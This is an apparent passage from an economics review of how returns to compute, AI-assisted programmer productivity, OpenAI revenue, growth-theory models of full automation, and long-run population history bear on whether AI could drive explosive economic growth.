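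The 2025 estimate relates the logarithm of time to the logarithm of compute, so it too is a power law. Speed is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.03, so doubling speed would take more than 11 tenfold increases in compute. In practice, a power law with an exponent this small is almost impossible to distinguish from logarithmic returns. METR's time horizon has grown far faster, roughly in proportion to training compute. The two differ partly because Merali kept the tasks fixed and short, so a better model could only speed up work that people could already finish within an hour. The time horizon grows when models complete longer tasks that earlier models usually failed.

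People also limited the quality of the work. On the analytical tasks, Merali had the models answer alone, and their grades rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in compute. The best models scored above 6 out of 7, while people averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they had. People improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse, even though a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay.

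Most participants came from an online recruitment platform and used a simple text chat, so experienced staff with better tools might do less damage. But if the pattern is common, experiments with AI assistants understate the returns to compute for models working alone. Those returns matter more for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would do most of the research.

### Programmers with more AI each month

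Software companies keep detailed records of who changed what, so researchers can follow programmers for years. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

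AI may not have caused the whole increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for changes among co-workers in the same months, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. This estimate leaves out anything that helped all the developers at once, including AI that reviews code. He et al. conclude that the true effect is between 1.5 and 2.1 times. The developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so even this range is less reliable than a result from a randomised experiment.

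The same records allow a rough estimate of the returns to using more AI. From July 2025 to April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. If the extra spending caused all of the increase, output grew in proportion to spending raised to the power 0.18, which means the last dollar added much less output than the first. But $856 a month is small next to a programmer's salary, so the spending could still have been well worth it.

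More code also meant more work for reviewers. The number of pull requests at the company tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. That is mildly reassuring about quality, although the reversal rate would not show whether code is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

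### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gains through to published software. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete tools suggest code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task independently and return finished changes. The table shows the increase each type of tool added 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

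| Stage of production | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – |

Together, the three tools raised commits by about 180 percent, projects by about 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. The release figure excludes autonomous agents because they can't release software themselves, but the commit figure includes them. Without agents, commits rose by about 140 percent, which makes the gap between commits and releases somewhat smaller.

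Gains shrink because at each stage people have to do something before the extra output is useful. They decide what to build, check that the pieces work together, and test the product before publishing it. Demirer and colleagues describe each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. From the autocomplete figures they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, their estimates imply that the next stage's output is multiplied by

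G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Tripling the lines of code raises the number of finished files by 53 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 59 percent. If we apply the formula at all five steps, tripling the code raises the number of releases by about 9 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by less than 10 percent.

This bound depends on people not shifting their effort between stages. Developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that firms could also form smaller teams and move people to the later stages. AI tools are starting to do work in those stages too. Interactive agents raised files, commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicts for a tool that only writes code, and autonomous agents open pull requests themselves.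 The number of releases may also be too crude a measure of output, since a team that publishes once a month could put twice as many features into each release.

It is less clear whether better models increased these gains. Among early users of Claude Code, Demirer et al. found that the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. He et al. found no clear extra gain for AI users over non-users after that release or two others. The choice of comparison group may explain much of the disagreement. He et al. compared developers within the same month, which removes any benefit that reached everyone. Only 36 developers in their study were still working without AI after the last release. Demirer et al. used a comparison group from the year before, so their estimate includes the effects of other things that changed in between.

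More apps are being published, but the available data show no matching rise in their use. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Downloads of new apps on Google's Android store and of new extensions for its Chrome browser did not rise either. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. These figures also exclude software that companies write for their own use and improvements to existing apps, where much of the benefit could lie.

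### Revenue and computing capacity

OpenAI's finance chief describes a much closer relation between compute and results. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) writes that the company's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute". Friar reports computing capacity in gigawatts of electrical power and revenue at an annualised rate (a year's sales at the current pace).

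| Year | Capacity (gigawatts) | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

The revenue figures fit an outside estimate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) estimates that annualised revenue rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025 and was on course to pass $20 billion by the end of that year.

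OpenAI's revenue growth was less regular in 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50 percent more than in the previous quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Annualised revenue then did not grow for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If OpenAI added capacity in those months, revenue per gigawatt fell. The level of revenue is also uncertain. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that the annualised figure fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of a different accounting treatment.

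Friar's figures suggest linear returns, but gigawatts measure electricity, and newer chips perform more operations for the same power. If operations per watt rose by 40 percent a year, compute would have grown about 19-fold from 2023 to 2025 while revenue grew tenfold, making revenue proportional to compute raised to the power 0.8. Counting better software as well would raise the growth in effective compute and lower the exponent.

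Even with a perfect measure of compute, the match between the two series would not show how much extra revenue a given increase in compute causes. When customers want more than a company can supply, its sales rise almost automatically with capacity. A hotel chain that is always full doubles its revenue when it doubles its rooms, even if the rooms are no better. Friar believes OpenAI was in this position and would have grown faster with more compute.

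Revenue also pays for compute. Friar writes that sales fund the next round of capacity and that OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears. When a company deliberately matches compute to revenue, the two will look proportional even if an unplanned increase in one would have little effect on the other.

Prices and models also changed in the same years. Because the cost of a given level of performance has fallen so fast, steady revenue per gigawatt could reflect far more use at far lower prices. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links that quarter's growth to demand for newer models and business products, and The Straits Times also mentions aggressive price cuts. To separate these causes, economists would need something like an unexpected data-centre delay, which changes capacity but not models or prices.

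Returns to inference compute, which is used to run models, should still be roughly proportional. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of the same model and serve twice as many customers, as long as there are customers willing to pay the same price. Merali varied the compute used in training, which changes how good each copy is. The same company can therefore have steeply diminishing returns to training compute and proportional returns to inference compute.

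### Is value super-exponential in capability?

If Altman is right that value rises super-exponentially with intelligence, each tenfold increase in resources should eventually raise value by a larger percentage than the last. Merali's translators earned about $0.19 more per minute for each tenfold increase in training compute, a constant amount, so the percentage gain shrinks. However, Merali fitted a straight line to a narrow range of models and could easily have missed an acceleration.

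OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled each time its capacity tripled, which is consistent with value growing in proportion to resources and only exponentially with intelligence. To justify ever-growing investment, however, resources must also bring in more than they cost. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company as a whole remains far from profitable, though its losses may partly reflect spending on future models.

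Altman's claim is most plausible for abilities that earlier models lacked. A model that can finish a month-long project might be worth far more than one that saves a few minutes on a half-hour task, and Merali's experiments could not measure that difference. But for the relation to be super-exponential, the percentage gains in value would have to keep growing; one large jump would not be enough. People may still need to review, test and find a use for what the models produce, which could limit those gains.

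## Growth theory: when output would be proportional to compute

Some economists have modelled a world in which AI also does the reviewing, testing and applying that now take people's time. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that output there would eventually be proportional to compute. The proof is short, and most of the dispute is about whether and how soon its assumptions could hold.

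### How output becomes linear in compute

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn compute into every kind of economically valuable work. Each kind must be possible with a finite, though possibly enormous, amount of compute. For physical work, he assumes that computers can control machines, and he counts the energy required as well as the compute. Where customers value the human touch, he assumes that enough extra compute can make up for its absence. He also assumes that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

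People or computers can do any type of work, and their contributions add up:

X = L + Q/α

Here X is the amount of one type of work done, L is the human labour used for it, Q is the compute used for it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. Output depends on the amounts of all types of work, with constant returns to scale, so doubling every amount doubles output.

Restrepo then divides work into two classes. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, meaning that output can't rise indefinitely unless the amount of this work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, and the value of an extra unit stays bounded. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and customer support as examples.

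Suppose only people maintained power lines while computers did everything else. As compute grew, everything else would become plentiful and maintenance would limit output. An extra hour of maintenance would rise in value until it was worth more than the compute needed to replace it, and firms would then automate it. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck, so compute eventually does some of the work in each. Supplementary work, which is not a bottleneck, may stay with people because its value never rises enough to justify the compute.

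Once this has happened, a worker's contribution has a price in compute. If someone does a job that would otherwise take five units of compute, those five units are free for use elsewhere. Restrepo calls this number the worker's compute-equivalent units, and takes it from the most compute-intensive job that the worker's skills allow. The economy then behaves as if it had a single pool of resources. If all work is bottleneck work, output is

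Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is now the economy's total compute, H is all human labour in compute-equivalent units, and A is output per unit. Constant returns make A a fixed number, since doubling the pool lets the economy do twice as much of everything. Supplementary work adds only a bounded amount.

Output is linear in compute from the start of this stage but becomes roughly proportional to it only later. If compute is 1,000 units and labour is worth another 500, doubling compute raises output by two thirds. With the same labour and a million units of compute, doubling compute almost exactly doubles output. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but wages do not, because each worker still saves a fixed amount of compute.

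On Restrepo's own figures, labour could matter for a long time. He cites estimates of 10^21 operations per second for all existing computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain. At those rates, the brains of several billion workers together perform more than 10^25 operations per second, so compute would have to grow at least ten-thousandfold to match them. This comparison is rough, because the computer estimate dates from 2023 and an AI system may need much less compute than a brain to do the same job.

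### From steady growth to accelerating growth

In this model, output eventually grows only as fast as compute. If compute grows by 10 percent a year, output growth settles at 10 percent and doesn't accelerate. Compute has lately grown much faster than that, partly because companies have spent a rising share of the world's income on it, but that share can't rise forever.

Restrepo also considers the case where compute is used for research. Better technology raises output per unit of compute, but ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and a parameter β measures how much harder. Output then grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of compute. If β is 3, compute growth of 10 percent a year gives output growth of about 13 percent. Growth is faster but still steady, and Restrepo concludes that explosive growth in output would require explosive growth in compute.

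He gets this result by taking the growth of compute as given, but companies buy compute out of what the economy produces. The simplest way to model this is to set output equal to productivity times capital, Y = A × K, and count chips as capital. If people invest 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, capital grows by 0.2 × A − 0.05 a year. When A is 0.4, that is 3 percent a year. If A doubles to 0.8, growth rises to 11 percent, and if it doubles again, to 27 percent.

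A constant A gives steady exponential growth, and a rising A gives a rising growth rate. In an ordinary economy, diminishing returns would hinder this growth because extra machines are of little use without workers to run them. Full automation removes that limit because machines do the workers' jobs too.

We can put this feedback into Restrepo's research model by letting a fixed share of output buy compute. With β at 3 and human labour too small to matter, each doubling of compute raises compute's growth rate by about 19 percent. If one doubling took ten years, the next would take 8.4 and the one after that 7.1, and infinitely many doublings would take about 63 years in total. This is hyperbolic growth, which physical limits would have to stop at some point. Restrepo's model therefore shows that an explosion under full automation requires output to feed back into compute, not that an explosion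 is impossible.

### Train once, deploy many

Restrepo assumes that the compute needed to replace a worker eventually settles at a fixed level, though further training can keep lowering it until then. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles output. A developer can train a model once and run any number of copies, while training a person improves only that worker.

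The argument needs two assumptions. First, running twice as many copies of a model produces twice as much output. Second, training and inference compute can substitute for each other, so a model trained with ten times the compute can produce the same output with 10^c times less inference compute. Output is then proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute and T is training compute. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output.

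The Hex experiments described earlier imply a c of about 1.2, and Ord's comparison of reinforcement learning with inference implies about 0.5. Even at 0.5, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2.8. But these figures come from games and benchmarks, where twice as many answers count as twice as much output. In a market, extra output may sell only at a lower price.

Epoch AI expects the increasing returns to last for only a limited number of doublings, because developers can usually trade one kind of compute for the other only over a few orders of magnitude, and every product needs some minimum amount of computation.

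To show what those doublings might do, Epoch AI describes an economy in which AI systems make chips, reinvest everything they produce, and devote a fixed share of the chips to training. Growth in this economy is hyperbolic. According to Epoch AI, each doubling of the chip stock also doubles training compute, which would double the growth rate if c is 1. Its equations instead give an increase of about 41 percent, because accumulated training compute grows more slowly than the number of chips. Growth still accelerates, but the model leaves out wear on chips, scarce materials and consumption.

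### When some tasks still need people

All these results change if compute can't do some essential task. How much they change depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

Take an economy with many equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5. Half of the tasks are automated. If a is the amount done of each automated task and b is the amount done of each remaining task, output is

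Y = 1 / (½ × 1/a + ½ × 1/b)

Output is 1 when a and b are both 1. If unlimited compute makes a infinite but people stay in their old jobs, b remains 1 and output only doubles. But the people who used to do the automated tasks can move to the other tasks, which doubles b and doubles output again. Output therefore rises at most fourfold, however much compute there is.

Compute gives poor returns as output approaches this limit. Once people have moved, raising a from 1 to 10 increases output from 1.33 to 3.33. Another tenfold increase brings it to 3.92, and a third to 3.99. These returns are worse than logarithmic, since each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

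The limit rises steeply as automation spreads. If people are equally productive at every task, the limit is (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)), where s is the share of tasks automated and σ is the elasticity.

| Share of tasks with unlimited automated output | Maximum output, elasticity 0.5 | Maximum output, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 720 times |
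| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Growth can be fast even when output has a limit. A fourfold increase over ten years is growth of about 15 percent a year, while the same increase over fifty years is less than 3 percent. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that growth could surge for a time if partial automation happens within about ten years, even though people remain necessary. In the model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated, but exceeding 30 percent a year requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The model's default elasticity is about 0.6, and lower values would delay the surge.

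### Weak links in the historical record

Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back the rest of production. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has made the best-known case that weak links will slow AI's effect on growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

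In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They support this value with estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which are below 1. Those estimates should be an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, because they include the effect of firms automating more tasks when machines get cheaper. The share of US business income paid to computers is further evidence. It fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent while computing power grew enormously, but should have risen if the elasticity were above 1.

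This is good evidence about computers that kept doing the same kinds of tasks, but weaker evidence about AI that takes over new ones. That limit matters because Jones and Tonetti estimate that TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower if American businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950. Machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, so the economy gained by moving work from people to machines. The 87 percent estimate depends on the rate of automation, which they measured by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when tasks were automated, an approach they call a "heroic measurement".

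Their projections depend on the same rate. If automation continues as it has across US business, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, where automation has been much faster, the last weak links disappear and income becomes infinite around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes more generally that large gains come only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

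Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider. Its forecast is higher mainly because the blog expects earlier automation. An elasticity estimated from past data can't settle that disagreement, because it measures how much unautomated tasks hold back output, not how long they will stay unautomated.

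### Scarce inputs and changing demand

Even if all human work were automated, output might not be proportional to compute, because other inputs could remain scarce. In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether doubling labour and compute would double output if the supply of inputs such as rare earth minerals stayed the same. If such inputs earned a tenth of income and could be replaced fairly easily, doubling everything else would raise output by about 87 percent. If nothing could replace them, they would eventually cap output, just as an unautomated task does. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which could postpone the limit for a long time, but this is an additional assumption.

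Thompson and colleagues also doubt that constant returns describe what people want. Restrepo's output function covers both how firms make goods and how much consumers value them. As people get richer, they spend more of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment. They can have enough of some goods, and value others only because few people have them. But Thompson and colleagues point out that if the tasks compute can do are enough for unlimited growth, AGI needn't do the others, such as playing sport, which nobody would pay to watch robots do.

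Their last objection concerns the supply of compute. The performance per dollar of conventional processors improved by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, but only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. If prices stopped falling, the economy could still expand by building more chips, as in the simple case of Y = A × K, but it would lose one source of rising productivity. High costs might also delay automation. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper than automation for many computer vision tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

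Ben Moll and Alex Imas use objections of this kind to forecast near-term growth in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and agree that it can lead to an economic explosion in a textbook growth model. But they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They have also bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

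They argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at the same time. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what is automated. Firms need buyers for the extra output and must invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value created. AI also has to automate research, so that technology itself grows explosively.

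The second assumption matters because GDP statistics weight the growth of each good by its share of spending. If the output of automated goods doubles in a year when they account for half of spending, they add about 50 percentage points to growth. If their prices have fallen so far that they account for only 5 percent, the same doubling adds about 5 points. An economy could therefore double its output of automated goods every year while its measured growth stayed in single digits.

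Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about how rich people will be at some future date before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year expands tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. This exercise helps people see what they are predicting, but it can't show that a tenfold increase won't happen.

### Do bottlenecks survive full automation?

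Tom Cunningham, an economist who previously worked at OpenAI, thinks many of these objections implicitly assume that AGI has not been reached. His April 2026 draft, *Taking AGI Literally*, defines AGI as a system that can do every task any human can, including physical tasks through a robot. If some task still needs a person, the economy has not reached AGI. On this definition, Jones and Tonetti's modest projections would be forecasts that full automation is decades away, and Cunningham questions why they are so confident about that.

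He starts his own calculation with 100 million AI workers, roughly the number of top-end AI chips he expects to exist in 2030, and doubles the number every year. If labour earns two thirds of income, doubling the workforce with the same capital raises output by about 59 percent, though he puts the increase at a third. Investment then raises capital too, and output is soon doubling roughly every year. He assumes that one chip can do the work of one person, which is far more optimistic than the brain estimates Restrepo cites.

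Cunningham doesn't think slow adoption would restrain growth much. Suppose potential output doubles every year and actual output closes only 3.5 percent of the gap between them each year, a half-life of about 20 years. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level and actual output has almost tripled. To restrain growth, regulation would have to hold output further and further below its potential, while the reward for evading it kept growing. He does accept that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth.

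His answer on human-made goods is less complete. He argues that even if people insist on human teachers and therapists, the output of every other good would still double each year. That is true of physical quantities, but measured GDP growth could still be slow if most spending moves to the teachers and therapists, which is what Moll and Imas's second assumption is about. Cunningham replies that for 200 years people have mostly moved in the other direction, from local tailors and musicians to factory clothes and recorded music. Those buyers switched when the alternatives were much cheaper, and it is hard to know how many people would do so when they are already rich.

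### What separates 15 percent growth from less than half a point

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from the Anthropic Institute (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), uses a single model of the US economy to quantify three scenarios to 2030. In the model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and only cognitive occupations, which employ about 62 percent of workers, are exposed to AI. The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios and compares each with an economy that grows by 2 percent a year without AI.

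| Assumption or result for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

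Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's work that AI does, which is 4 percent in the modest scenario and 30 percent in the extreme one, compared with 1.4 percent in mid-2026. The effect on TFP is roughly proportional to this share times the logarithm of the productivity gain. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, the reach of AI grows by a factor of 2.5, its use within that reach by a factor of 3, and the logarithm of the gain by a factor of 2.7, which makes the effect about 20 times as large. Better models alone would therefore explain only part of the difference. Anton Korinek told Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

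TFP in the extreme scenario is 13.4 percent higher than without AI, but GDP is 32.4 percent higher, mainly because investment makes the capital stock 56 percent larger. The GDP gain falls to 21 percent when Korinek and colleagues make capital harder to expand, and rises to 43 percent when they assume that investors will supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return.

Research contributes very little to growth. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI, because the benefits of extra research build up slowly and research still depends on physical tasks. The 15 percent growth in that scenario comes from moving a large share of work to AI within a few years, and growth would fall back once that move was complete unless something else sustained it. Moll and Imas's fifth assumption is therefore not necessary for a short period of double-digit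 growth, though it may be for a long one.

The model can't show whether an intelligence explosion would sustain it, because the model leaves out any feedback from research to better AI, doesn't separate compute from other capital, and excludes rapid progress in robotics. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that these omissions prevent the model from producing an explosion, and that its research effects are probably a lower bound. They also find that almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, because all three start from the same measurements of AI use in 2026.

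## The long record of population and economic growth

Nobody has yet observed the automated economies that growth theorists model. History offers a different kind of evidence, because economic growth seems to have sped up as the human population grew. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500. A third would mean explosive growth of 30 percent a year, and would come within decades if the pattern continued.

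US income per person, however, has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Which trend is the better guide to the future depends on what caused the long acceleration and whether that cause still operates.

### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) combines two older ideas to explain the acceleration. The first is that any number of people can use the same invention. Inventing a better plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million do. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population.

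The second idea comes from Thomas Malthus. When technology raises incomes, population grows until the extra people, sharing the same land, push income per person back down. Population therefore depends on technology. If land earns a third of income, a 10 percent improvement in technology supports about 33 percent more people.

Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself:

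growth rate of P = k × P

Here P is population and k is a constant. When population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. The solution is P = 1/(k × (T − t)), where t is the current date and T is the date when the curve reaches infinity. If T is 1,000 years away, population doubles after 500 years, again after another 250, and again after another 125. This is hyperbolic growth, as in the version of Restrepo's model where output funds compute.

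In 1960, the electrical engineers von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to population estimates. They concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and population is growing at most about half as fast as it did at its peak rate.

Kremer tested the theory on population estimates going back a million years. The last column below shows the growth rate divided by population, which would be constant if growth were exactly proportional to population.

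| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year over the following period | Percentage points of growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.3 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.6 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.6 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.4 |

The fit is good from 1500 to 1960 and erratic before that. Across all the data, population accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, but the high rates of the last two centuries strongly influence that figure.

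Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological change. Jones (2022) summarizes this evidence in *The End of Economic Growth?* and mentions that Tasmania lost technology over thousands of years and that the small population of nearby Flinders Island died out. Kremer's comparison doesn't rely on the shape of a world population curve, but it covers only a few societies, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

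### A forecast from 12,000 years of output

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied a more general version of the equation to the output of the whole world. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assumes that

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, growth follows the simple version of Kremer's theory. Any B above 0 sends output to infinity at a finite date.

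The full model also includes depreciation and random shocks. A plague or an early invention changes output, which changes later growth, so the model gives a range of possible histories. To estimate output, Roodman multiplied population estimates going back to 10,000 BC by estimates of income per person. The best fit has a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about two thirds as long.

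In the fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69. Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50 percent chance of growth reaching 30 percent a year by 2043. Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, because the supply of usable energy limits it. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could collapse as well as accelerate.

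The model predicts recent decades poorly. When Roodman predicted each observation using only earlier ones, actual output was unusually high relative to the predictions during the first century of the industrial revolution and unusually low from 1960 onwards. Extending the data from 2000 to 2019 moved the median date from 2031 to 2047.

If we leave out shocks and depreciation, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. By this rough calculation, an explosion in 2047 would have required growth of more than 6 percent a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7 percent a year. The forecast therefore depends on growth first returning to a trend it left decades ago.

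### Total growth and growth per person

The growth rate of total output is roughly the growth rate of population plus that of output per person. In the estimates Roodman uses, by the economic historian Angus Maddison, average income rose by only about a fifth between AD 1 and 1500, from $467 to $566 a year, while population grew 2.5-fold. For most of the record, accelerating output reflects faster population growth, while most people stayed poor.

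The hyperbolic equation describes income per person poorly. When Roodman fitted it to that series and simulated history from 10,000 BC, the median path reached infinity by 6600 BC. Actual incomes stayed almost flat for too long and then rose too suddenly for the equation to match.

The steady 2 percent trend, by contrast, is growth per person in countries with the most advanced technology. It can continue while total growth slows. US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. If income per person had grown at its long-run average of 1.7 percent a year in both decades, total growth would have fallen from 4.6 to 2.4 percent. A fall in total growth therefore doesn't by itself show that technological progress has slowed.

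### Why population growth stopped accelerating

World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. The average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s even as people became much richer, so more output no longer led to more people.

Kremer has an explanation for this too. Population can grow only so fast, even when food is plentiful. Technological progress eventually outpaced that limit, so income per person rose. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, partly because higher wages mean they give up more income for each hour of childcare, and partly because they spend more on educating each child. Faster technological progress therefore weakened the link between rising income and population growth, which had helped speed up that progress.

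Davidson dates this break to about 1880, well before world population growth peaked. His date refers to the demographic transition in the leading economies, where output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900. Population growth remained high for much longer in poorer countries.

### Growth when ideas get harder to find

In 1995, Charles Jones, the economist known for the weak-links argument, proposed an idea production function that fits the modern period better. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes it as

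growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

where A is the level of technology and R is the number of researchers. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of discovery, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work. As in Restrepo's model, β measures how much harder ideas get to find. In the simple version of Kremer's theory, λ is 1 and β is 0, so a larger population produces permanently faster growth.

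Suppose that β is above 0 and the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n. For technology to grow at a constant rate g, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant, so R^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate. That means λn = βg, and therefore

g = λn / β

So long-run growth is proportional to growth in the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers once raises the growth rate only temporarily, because ideas then become harder to find. The share of people doing research can't rise forever, so eventually the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. With λ at 1, β at 3 and population growth of 1 percent a year, technology grows by about 0.3 percent a year.

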